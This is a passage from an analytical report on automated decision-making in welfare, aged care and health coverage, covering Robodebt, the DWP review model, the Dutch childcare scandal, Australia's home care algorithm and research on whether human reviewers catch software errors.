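By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to figures before the Federal Court when it approved a class action settlement in 2021. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the number of people affected at half a million and the eventual cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. They write that the stress contributed to self-harm in some cases.

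An official who signed each letter would not have caught the error if she had seen only the same average. A general permission to automate, such as Australia's section 6A or New Zealand's new power, does little to show whether a particular use is lawful. New Zealand's standard requires automated decisions to be lawful, but the ministry checks this itself, as the Australian government did.

### Australia's rules after Robodebt

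In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended that the government consider legislation to create a consistent framework for automation in public services. It said people should have a clear route to a review. Departments should disclose that they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, according to the commission. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

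Publishing the rules would have helped, because averaging is easy to understand and its flaw is easy to find. But claimants and welfare lawyers were already complaining about averaging in early 2017, and the government kept using it for almost three more years. The audit body may be the more important proposal, because experts who can see an error also need someone with the power to stop it.

In July 2026, three years after the commission reported, the federal government announced a framework for regulating automated decisions. The Attorney-General will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Claimants gain no new rights from the announcement until Parliament legislates. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has proposed her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, but private members' bills rarely become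 law without the government's support.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions they make with computer programs. The privacy regulator has been preparing guidance. According to the Law Society Journal, committees of the New South Wales Law Society argued that the guidance should also consider whether the notice is effective for the people affected. Their concern is reasonable, because very few people read a privacy policy before claiming a benefit.

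In June, Santow and Sacher objected to another bill, which would allow automated decisions in Australia's disability insurance scheme with few safeguards. They want legislation to specify which decisions are safe to automate, much like the list New Zealand has just repealed.

### Britain's test of a model that chooses whom to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model on live claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The model helps choose claims for a "targeted case review", in which staff check whether a payment is correct, but it does not decide whether anyone gets paid.

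The department argues that better selection would reduce fraud and incorrect payments. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a spokesperson as saying that targeted reviews had already saved £1.7 billion and that a member of staff would always decide the selected cases. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said it would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

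In the EU such a model would be high-risk under point 5(a) of the AI Act, even if staff made every decision. That seems right, because being selected for review is itself a burden. A claimant under review may have to send several months of bank statements and answer questions about her rent, her savings and who lives with her. If she doesn't respond, she can lose her payments, even if she is entitled to them and nobody has found an error. This is a serious risk for people who are ill or struggle with forms.

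She is also unlikely to learn why the model picked her, because the department keeps some of the criteria secret so that fraudsters can't avoid them. It has withheld details of its safeguards too. In *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, a thread on the welfare advisers' forum rightsnet, an adviser describes two of the department's data protection assessments for these reviews. The department blacked out one section of the first completely, and in the second it disclosed only one sentence of that section, the one quoted in the thread's title.

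### Seventy-nine out of a hundred

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. That means that 79 of every 100 people reviewed had been receiving the right amount. If *p* is the share of reviews that find an error, the number of people reviewed unnecessarily for each error found is

*(1 − p) ÷ p = 0.79 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 3.8*

A payment error isn't necessarily fraud, since it can be an honest mistake by the claimant or a mistake by the department.

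This figure can be evidence for the model as well as against reviews. The next table shows how many reviews it would take to find 21,000 errors if the model were better or worse at selecting claims.

| Reviews that find an error | Reviews needed | People reviewed who had the right payment | For each error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 140,000 | 119,000 | 5.7 |
| 21% | 100,000 | 79,000 | 3.8 |
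| 30% | 70,000 | 49,000 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 42,000 | 21,000 | 1.0 |

If the model raised the share of reviews that find an error from 21% to 30%, the department could find the same number of errors while reviewing 30,000 fewer people. Claimants would benefit only if the department did fewer reviews. If it still did 100,000, it would find 9,000 more errors and review 70,000 people whose payments were correct.

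To judge the model, the department also needs to know how often it would find errors in randomly chosen claims. If 20% of those claims had errors, a rate of 21% among flagged claims would mean the model was barely better than random selection. The problem resembles the one in the bail studies, because the department learns about errors only in the claims it reviews. It could add some randomly chosen claims to each official's pile without identifying them, so that the official examines them as carefully as the flagged ones and the comparison is fair.

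An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose reviews find errors for 25 in 100 claimants without a disability but only 12 in 100 disabled claimants. The model would be selecting disabled people on weaker grounds, with 7.3 unnecessary reviews for each error found among them, compared with 3 among claimants without a disability.

The Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged claimants who were older, disabled or from outside the UK. In 2024, the department released its own analysis of a model used to detect fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, nationality and other characteristics. The department had no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a human makes the final decision.

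That answer doesn't address the finding, because human decisions in individual cases are a good safeguard against wrongly stopping a payment but do almost nothing to prevent the wrong people from being chosen for investigation. An official can decide that a disabled claimant's payment was correct all along, but by then the claimant has already worried for weeks. The official also can't see the bias from the flagged files alone, so somebody has to look at the whole set of selections.

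### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Flagging claims can lead to great damage, as it did in the Netherlands. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little to test beyond a general suspicion.

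Parents also got into trouble for reasons other than the model. Investigators targeted whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the authority applied the law extremely harshly. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or couldn't prove that she had paid it, might have to repay the entire benefit for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority could also refuse a reasonable repayment plan to parents it labelled as fraudsters.

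Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost homes, jobs or relationships. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Human decision-makers handled the flagged cases, but that didn't save the parents. A better model would not have saved all of them either, because the all-or-nothing repayments would have ruined families however the authority chose them. An agency assessing the risk of a flagging tool should therefore include what happens to people after they are flagged. Britain's reviews look much less dangerous on that measure, as long as a claimant with a minor error has to repay only the amount overpaid.

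### Amsterdam's fraud model

Amsterdam later tried to build a fair version. Its model, Smart Check, flagged applications for social assistance that might need investigation. The city left out nationality, gender and postcode, and used a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It also let outsiders examine the results, which few agencies have done.

Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias. When the city tested the first version on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. A model can pick up such a difference from other facts correlated with nationality. The developers gave different weights to cases in the training data, and the gap narrowed.

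The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to help, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

Amsterdam's pilot shows that a correction that works on old cases may not hold for new applicants, so an agency has to keep measuring after launch. Amsterdam could stop early because it had decided in advance to compare the groups with each other and the model with its staff. A single pilot in one city is too little evidence to conclude that fair fraud models are impossible.

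The DWP could publish the same comparisons from its own trial: how many people the model selected from each group, how many of them had an error in their claim, and the results from a random selection. It could do this without revealing which facts lead the model to flag a claim.

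## Overriding the result in care and coverage assessments

In Australia's system for funding home care, a trained assessor may spend up to three hours with an older person, but software then sets the funding level, and the official who signs the decision can't change it. By contrast, when a fraud model flags a claim, an official still decides it. The home care assessment is largely medical, since it depends on how well someone walks, remembers and washes, but its result is an amount of public money. Doctors can normally depart from what software recommends, but Australia treats this clinical judgment like a benefit decision, where officials often have to follow a fixed rule.

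### From the interview to the funding level

Support at Home began in November 2025 and pays for services such as nursing and cleaning for older people who live at home. Assessors must use the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with 13 sections. It includes established clinical scales, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care assessment manual* (2026) describes. One scale screens for depression with 15 yes-or-no questions about the past week. Another rates mobility by what a person can do, even if she rarely does it.

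An algorithm converts the recorded answers into a classification. According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, it considers first the person's abilities, then how well her existing help meets her needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of people with similar abilities.

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). The budgets range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A separate algorithm sets that person's priority for receiving the money.

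An official called an assessment delegate then makes the legal decision. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, from the department, answered that delegates check whether the assessor has completed the tool properly and whether the answers describe the person accurately. Delegates therefore have authority over the description of the applicant but not over the resulting funding.

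Assessors can also write notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes help with the support plan, which sets out how to use the budget. If the form has no box for a relevant fact, that fact can affect the plan but not the size of the budget.

### Where the ban comes from

Rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 defines the criteria for each level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule contains nothing about overriding an assessment and that the ban on doing so appears only in guidance. The department argues in its papers that the ban follows from the criteria, because a person who meets the definition of level 5 is at level 5, and a delegate has no power to choose another level.

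The department is probably right about the law, since an income formula removes discretion in the same way. But that reading would let the government take away clinical discretion without any provision openly saying so. The Rules also specify the first two layers of the calculation but not the regression equations in the third, which give each compounding factor a numerical weight. An assessor who sees only the resulting level can't independently check the basis for it, though the FDA expects clinical software that stays outside device law to allow such a check.

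Assessors may still depart from the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, including end-of-life care, but they cannot move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

The evidence for removing the override is thin. In a small trial in 2022, actors played the older people and assessors could override the tool. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 real assessments over three months, which it now cites when asked how it knows the algorithm will give the right result. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the data, mainly considered whether they were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system could replace the human decision-maker.

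Taylor Fry also found that fewer than 3% of those people (at most about 660) had completed each incontinence or depression scale, probably because the others didn't meet the criteria for taking it. Even so, this leaves the department with little data about people with these problems.

### Consistency and clinical judgment

The government's best argument is that the old system was inconsistent. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Unless older people in those places were much frailer, assessors were applying different standards.

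Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because someone who can't find a carer will also leave money unspent.

Davy argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that consistency isn't the same as fairness, especially when the standard is hidden and the person doesn't fit its categories. The department says the algorithm relies on assessors recording their advice properly. Independent MP Monique Ryan responded in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* that the output can be wrong even when the input is right.

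A patient with motor neurone disease, for example, may manage fairly well on the day of the interview and be unable to feed herself a few months later. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease, after the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. Better recording would not have solved this if the form mostly measured what patients could do on the day of the interview.

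People made 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, up from 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department had finalised 606 of them. Of the 224 decisions it either changed or upheld, it changed 132 (59%). People withdrew many of the other requests or had no legal standing to bring them. The 59% can't be the error rate for everyone assessed, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review.

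The department could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of cases and having two assessors each write down the level they would choose before anyone runs the algorithm. This would show how often assessors disagree with each other and with the algorithm, and whether its levels tend to be lower than theirs. At the Senate hearing, officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

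### Changing the answers

Since 29 June 2026, delegates have been able to return a finished assessment to the assessor for correction. They can see both the original and revised results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround that spares the department from admitting a problem.

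Asking assessors to reconsider their answers is a useful way to fix mistakes, but it also gives them an incentive to choose answers for the funding they produce. A delegate who thinks level 4 is too low cannot write "level 5" and explain why, but she can ask the assessor to reconsider whether the applicant "needs help" with stairs or only "has difficulty". If both answers are defensible, the assessor may choose the one that produces more money. Clinical judgment then affects the result without anyone recording it as judgment, and the altered answers are less useful for improving the algorithm. An open override with written reasons would avoid both problems.

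### The Senate bill and its cost

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let qualified assessors replace a result when they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could ask for a reassessment.

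The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost A$6–11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. A rough calculation suggests how many overrides the cost figure implies. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The average step between levels is about A$9,600 a year. If the estimate covers four years, the usual period for Australian budgets, then:

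*A$6 billion ÷ 4 ÷ A$9,600 ≈ 156,000 people moved up one level*

That is 40% of everyone with a package, or 73% on the higher estimate. These figures are hard to reconcile with Rae's other statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". They would make more sense if he expected assessors to override the tool generously, as the old 60% figure suggests some might.

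An override that can only raise a person's level of help costs more than one that can also lower it. Suppose the algorithm places 100 people one level too low and 100 one level too high. Correcting all 200 would leave total spending about the same, but correcting only the first group would add the full cost of raising their levels. That could delay care for others if the government doesn't add money, and more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help in June.

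On the day of the vote, Rae promised a narrower alternative in which a delegate could escalate an unusual case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to change the result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects this process to begin in January 2027, and that an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

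Sending exceptions to one office should keep them more consistent than leaving them to every assessor. But the person who decides will not have met the applicant, and a case reaches that office only if a delegate recognises it as exceptional. Yesil (2026) reported in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee again called in November 2026 for a law change to let assessors override the algorithm themselves.

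### Letting a computer evaluate disability needs

Planners for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, have given people with similar needs different budgets. The government argues for standardising those budgets largely on the grounds of consistency and controlling the scheme's cost. The government's 2026 bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning judgments about whether the facts meet a standard. The scheme's established test of whether a support is "reasonable and necessary" requires such a judgment.

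The aged care rules turned much of the judgment into written criteria before software applied them. The bill that prompted Santow and Sacher to call for a statutory list includes a power to make evaluative determinations, which could let software apply an open-ended standard. That is harder to check than written criteria because Parliament hasn't specified what the decision depends on. Davy worries that scoring tools will reduce disability to numbers whose weights outsiders can't see.

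The bill's supporters can fairly reply that planners also apply the open standard differently, often without making their reasoning clear. That inconsistency is a good reason to give planners a common starting point, but not a reason to prevent them from changing a result they find doesn't fit.

### American rules on refusing care

American law on health coverage puts much more weight on the individual case. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable health professional must review the case before a plan refuses all or part of a request on medical grounds.

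The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions. But a plan can't end someone's nursing home care just because software predicted she would be ready to leave by a certain date. It has to look at her actual condition.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity at the insurers it covers. Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may make that decision. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, wholly or partly. State laws like these mostly do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs.

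### nH Predict

The litigation over nH Predict shows why a right to override software may not be enough. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. UnitedHealth, which later bought the company that developed it, says the tool only guides staff and does not decide coverage.

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day prediction, that allows a difference of less than five hours. Unlike Australia's assessors, who have no legal power to override the result, these American employees could in theory disagree with the tool. But if the reporting is accurate, doing so regularly would have made them miss their target, so they may have had little power to override it in practice.

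Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They said that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That overturn rate is high enough to justify checking a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed, though, as with the Australian reviews, it doesn't give the error rate for all denials.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law preempted them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The remaining claims concern whether the company kept that promise, so the court could rule on them without deciding how accurate nH Predict is.

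### WISeR

Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, has traditionally required little prior authorisation (approval before treatment). In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including some skin substitutes and knee surgery for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet the coverage rules.

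Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance. A company can therefore earn more when its clinicians refuse more requests. The human review is still useful, but it would be a stronger safeguard if someone without a stake in the savings regularly checked a sample of the refusals.

### Requiring a human only for denials

Several of these rules let software approve a request but require a clinician to refuse it.

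| System | What software may settle | What a clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Support at Home now | The level of ongoing care | Records and corrects the answers |
| Support at Home under the Senate bill | The level, unless an assessor finds it too low | May raise the result |
| Medicare Advantage | Approvals | Reviews full and partial refusals on medical grounds |
| California's SB 1120 | Approvals | Decides whether to deny, delay or modify care |
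| WISeR | Approvals | Makes any refusal |

As with Scotland's rule against automated refusals, requiring human review only for refusals makes sense when a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. A missed cancer usually harms a patient more than paying for an unnecessary scan harms an insurer. Reviewing only refusals also saves a great deal of work. Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million, or 6.4%, according to the health research organisation KFF, so reviewers would need to read about one file in 16.

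The argument is weaker when the treatment itself can do harm. If software wrongly approves unnecessary knee surgery, the patient bears the risks of the operation and is unlikely to appeal, because her doctor requested it. Insurers should therefore have clinicians check a sample of approvals too, particularly for risky procedures.

The rule also does not ensure that a clinician considers the refusal properly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed rejections of over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A reviewer who sees only cases that software has flagged for refusal may also start to assume that they should be refused.

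It can also be hard to decide what counts as a denial. If an American doctor asks for 20 days of rehabilitation, an offer of 12 is plainly a partial refusal. But an older Australian asks for an assessment without naming a level of care. If the algorithm gives her level 3 when she needs level 5, she has formally been approved, even though her budget may be many thousands of dollars too low. A rule that required human review only for denials would not cover her case.

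Australia could solve this by having the assessor record a recommended level before seeing the algorithm's result. If the algorithm gave a lower level, that would count as a partial refusal, and a second clinician would review it. If it gave a higher level, the award could go ahead, with a sample of those cases checked later. This would cost more than the present system, but far less than a second review of every assessment, as long as the assessor and the algorithm usually agreed.

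## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Courts, hospitals and benefit agencies rely on human reviewers to notice a good share of the software's mistakes. A second clinician who reviews a low home care award, for example, helps the applicant only if she notices that the award is wrong. The same is true of a judge who approves an AI summary or an official who checks a flagged claim. Researchers have tested many times whether reviewers notice such mistakes, most thoroughly in medicine, and the results range from alarming to very good.

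### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds providers. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
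- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the hospital, court or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that these deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk.

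Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider can warn about automation bias in its manual, but it doesn't decide how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

### The 2026 checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor wrote its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for EU institutions to assess their own arrangements, and says it is not a test of legal compliance. Much of it concerns working conditions. The checklist recommends that reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while they review, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends that two people independently check decisions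 with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.

The most useful checks are probably those that measure whether reviewers notice errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests regularly planting errors in reviewers' work, where this can't harm anyone, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. An institution should also test how well its staff decide without the system, log every override, and audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%. Planted errors are limited to those someone has thought of, and real errors may be more unusual.

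The EDPS warns that human oversight is not a "silver bullet". It says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, nobody should put it into production until its developers have dealt with the risks. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* shows what such a system might look like. The tool's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 chest scans, sometimes only in a nodule's size or location. A specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the report in all but two. The radiologists were evidently reliable, but a hospital would gain little from a tool they had to correct on five scans out of six.

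### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks people can't provide the oversight that most oversight policies depend on. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

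An agency can get around the first kind of policy with a token reviewer. Green objects to the other kinds on the grounds that people with real discretion also tend to use it badly. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores to detain people, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

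He also sees a contradiction when an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to correct its predictions. Correcting them can be harder than making the predictions in the first place.

Green thinks ineffective review does harm as well as wasting money, because it makes people comfortable with tools that nobody should use. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of COMPAS risk scores partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. Green replies that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to have it.

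Human review also gives an institution someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on the basis of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

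Green would require an agency to write a report before adopting an algorithm, showing that the tool is trustworthy and suits the decision, and that staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. Researchers would first run experiments with lay people, then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

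In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) largely agree with Green and compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse where the AI outperformed people and better where it did not.

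That comparison is a strict test, though. A hospital may reasonably accept a radiologist and a tool that together do slightly worse than the tool alone, if the radiologist catches the rare mistake that would kill a patient.

### The case for better-designed review

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail and create an illusion of control. They treat this as a design problem in their 2026 framework, which draws on law, psychology and computer science. To notice an error, a reviewer needs information that reveals it, a way of spotting that information and the knowledge to interpret it. To act on the error, the reviewer needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is practical in the time available.

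An official who saw only Robodebt's averaged income figures would have failed at the framework's first step, however well trained she was. The framework is useful for finding gaps like this. Gaube and colleagues tried it on four uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, and found that it helped people define roles and notice risks. This does not show that reviewers who follow it catch more errors.

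One of the better replies to Green comes from a case he cites. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff see a risk score when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault caused some of the scores to be miscalculated. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records.

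*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting reoffending. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job.

Green seems right that an agency should have to show its reviewers can do the job. His claim that people are unable to do it is too general. He himself allows that review might improve, and says that how much is an open empirical question.

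### Wrong advice on mammograms

Experts can make serious errors even when doing their own job. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. The researchers showed them a category that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

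| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the misleading cases wrong. The drop somewhat overstates the harm, because correct advice presumably raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Still, this is strong evidence that a specialist can miss a wrong answer even with the image in front of her.

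In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether or not the researchers labelled it as coming from AI. People had written all the advice. The machine may therefore not be the main problem, and one human reader's mistaken opinion could similarly mislead a second human reader who sees it.

Doctors can also trust a tool too little. The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested AI in the screening of nearly 55,000 Swedish women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists tended to agree with the software too often when it had wrongly flagged a mammogram and not often enough when it was right. They were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than the software's, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. They therefore needed to get better at recognizing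 when the software was wrong, because simply being told to trust it more or less would not have helped.

Reviewers' trust in AI also changes as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data covered 117,063 scans. In the first year the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

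The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. Death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but they are only a rough measure of whether scans were misread. The hospitals could find out more by having experts reread a sample of accepted flags from each year. If the share of false flags rose over time, the radiologists probably became less careful.

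### Selective adherence among officials

Officials may also follow a machine's advice only when it fits their prior beliefs, which is called selective adherence. This can be worse than following every recommendation, because it can lead to unfair results even when the tool is fair.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on how people use advice from algorithms and human experts. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of each teacher's performance. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the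 expert.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they may have differed from the public all along, or behaved better because the decisions were imaginary. The evidence for selective adherence among civil servants is therefore weaker than the evidence for automation bias among radiologists. Green mentions judges who, in real cases, treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently. This is worrying, but we can't tell from such figures what a judge believed beforehand.

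An agency can use its override log to check whether officials override scores more often for some groups than for others. If they override high fraud scores for 20% of Dutch-born claimants and 5% of others, someone should reread those files. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as scores that were less accurate for one group.

### Explanations, effort and workload

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the software explain its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, an official can easily check an explanation that points to one line of a claimant's payslip, but not one that lists the weights of 40 variables.

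Having people decide before they see the recommendation also helps, and Quebec's courts suggest that judges do this. This approach is one of the few remedies with experimental support, and Green thinks it is promising.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took a little extra work. Many agencies let staff accept a result with one click but require written reasons for an override. Those reasons are valuable for later audits. An agency could keep them and make the effort more equal by also asking staff for a sentence of reasons when they accept a result, at least in a random sample of cases.

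*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found they relied less. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

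Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, cited by Gaube and colleagues) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when the same doctors worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. Other things may have changed over those months, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline, but it supports the EDPS's advice to test people without the system from time to time.

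### The study of 32,501 scans

The results of a large American study are much more favorable to human review. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism over 18 months and published the results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Respiratory Therapy reports that the radiologists and an AI tool made by Aidoc agreed on 97.8% of scans. Specialists in chest imaging reviewed the rest and found the radiologist right in 88.7% of them. The radiologists found 483 clots that the software missed, 15% of all confirmed cases.

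The team had earlier presented a lower figure for the same number of scans. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* gives 708 disagreements, with the radiologist right in 545 (77%) and the AI right in 163. The later figure implies that the AI was right in only about 80. Presumably the specialists' judgments or the team's classification of the cases changed in between, which suggests that even the expert answer is somewhat uncertain.

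The result also does not hold everywhere. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' reports with an AI tool's output for 3,316 patients with suspected clots. The reports missed 60 clots and included 9 false alarms, while the tool missed 23 and raised 2 false alarms. Most of the clots missing from the reports were in the smallest branches, but a hospital with these results would have made more errors of both kinds by always following the radiologist than by always following the tool.

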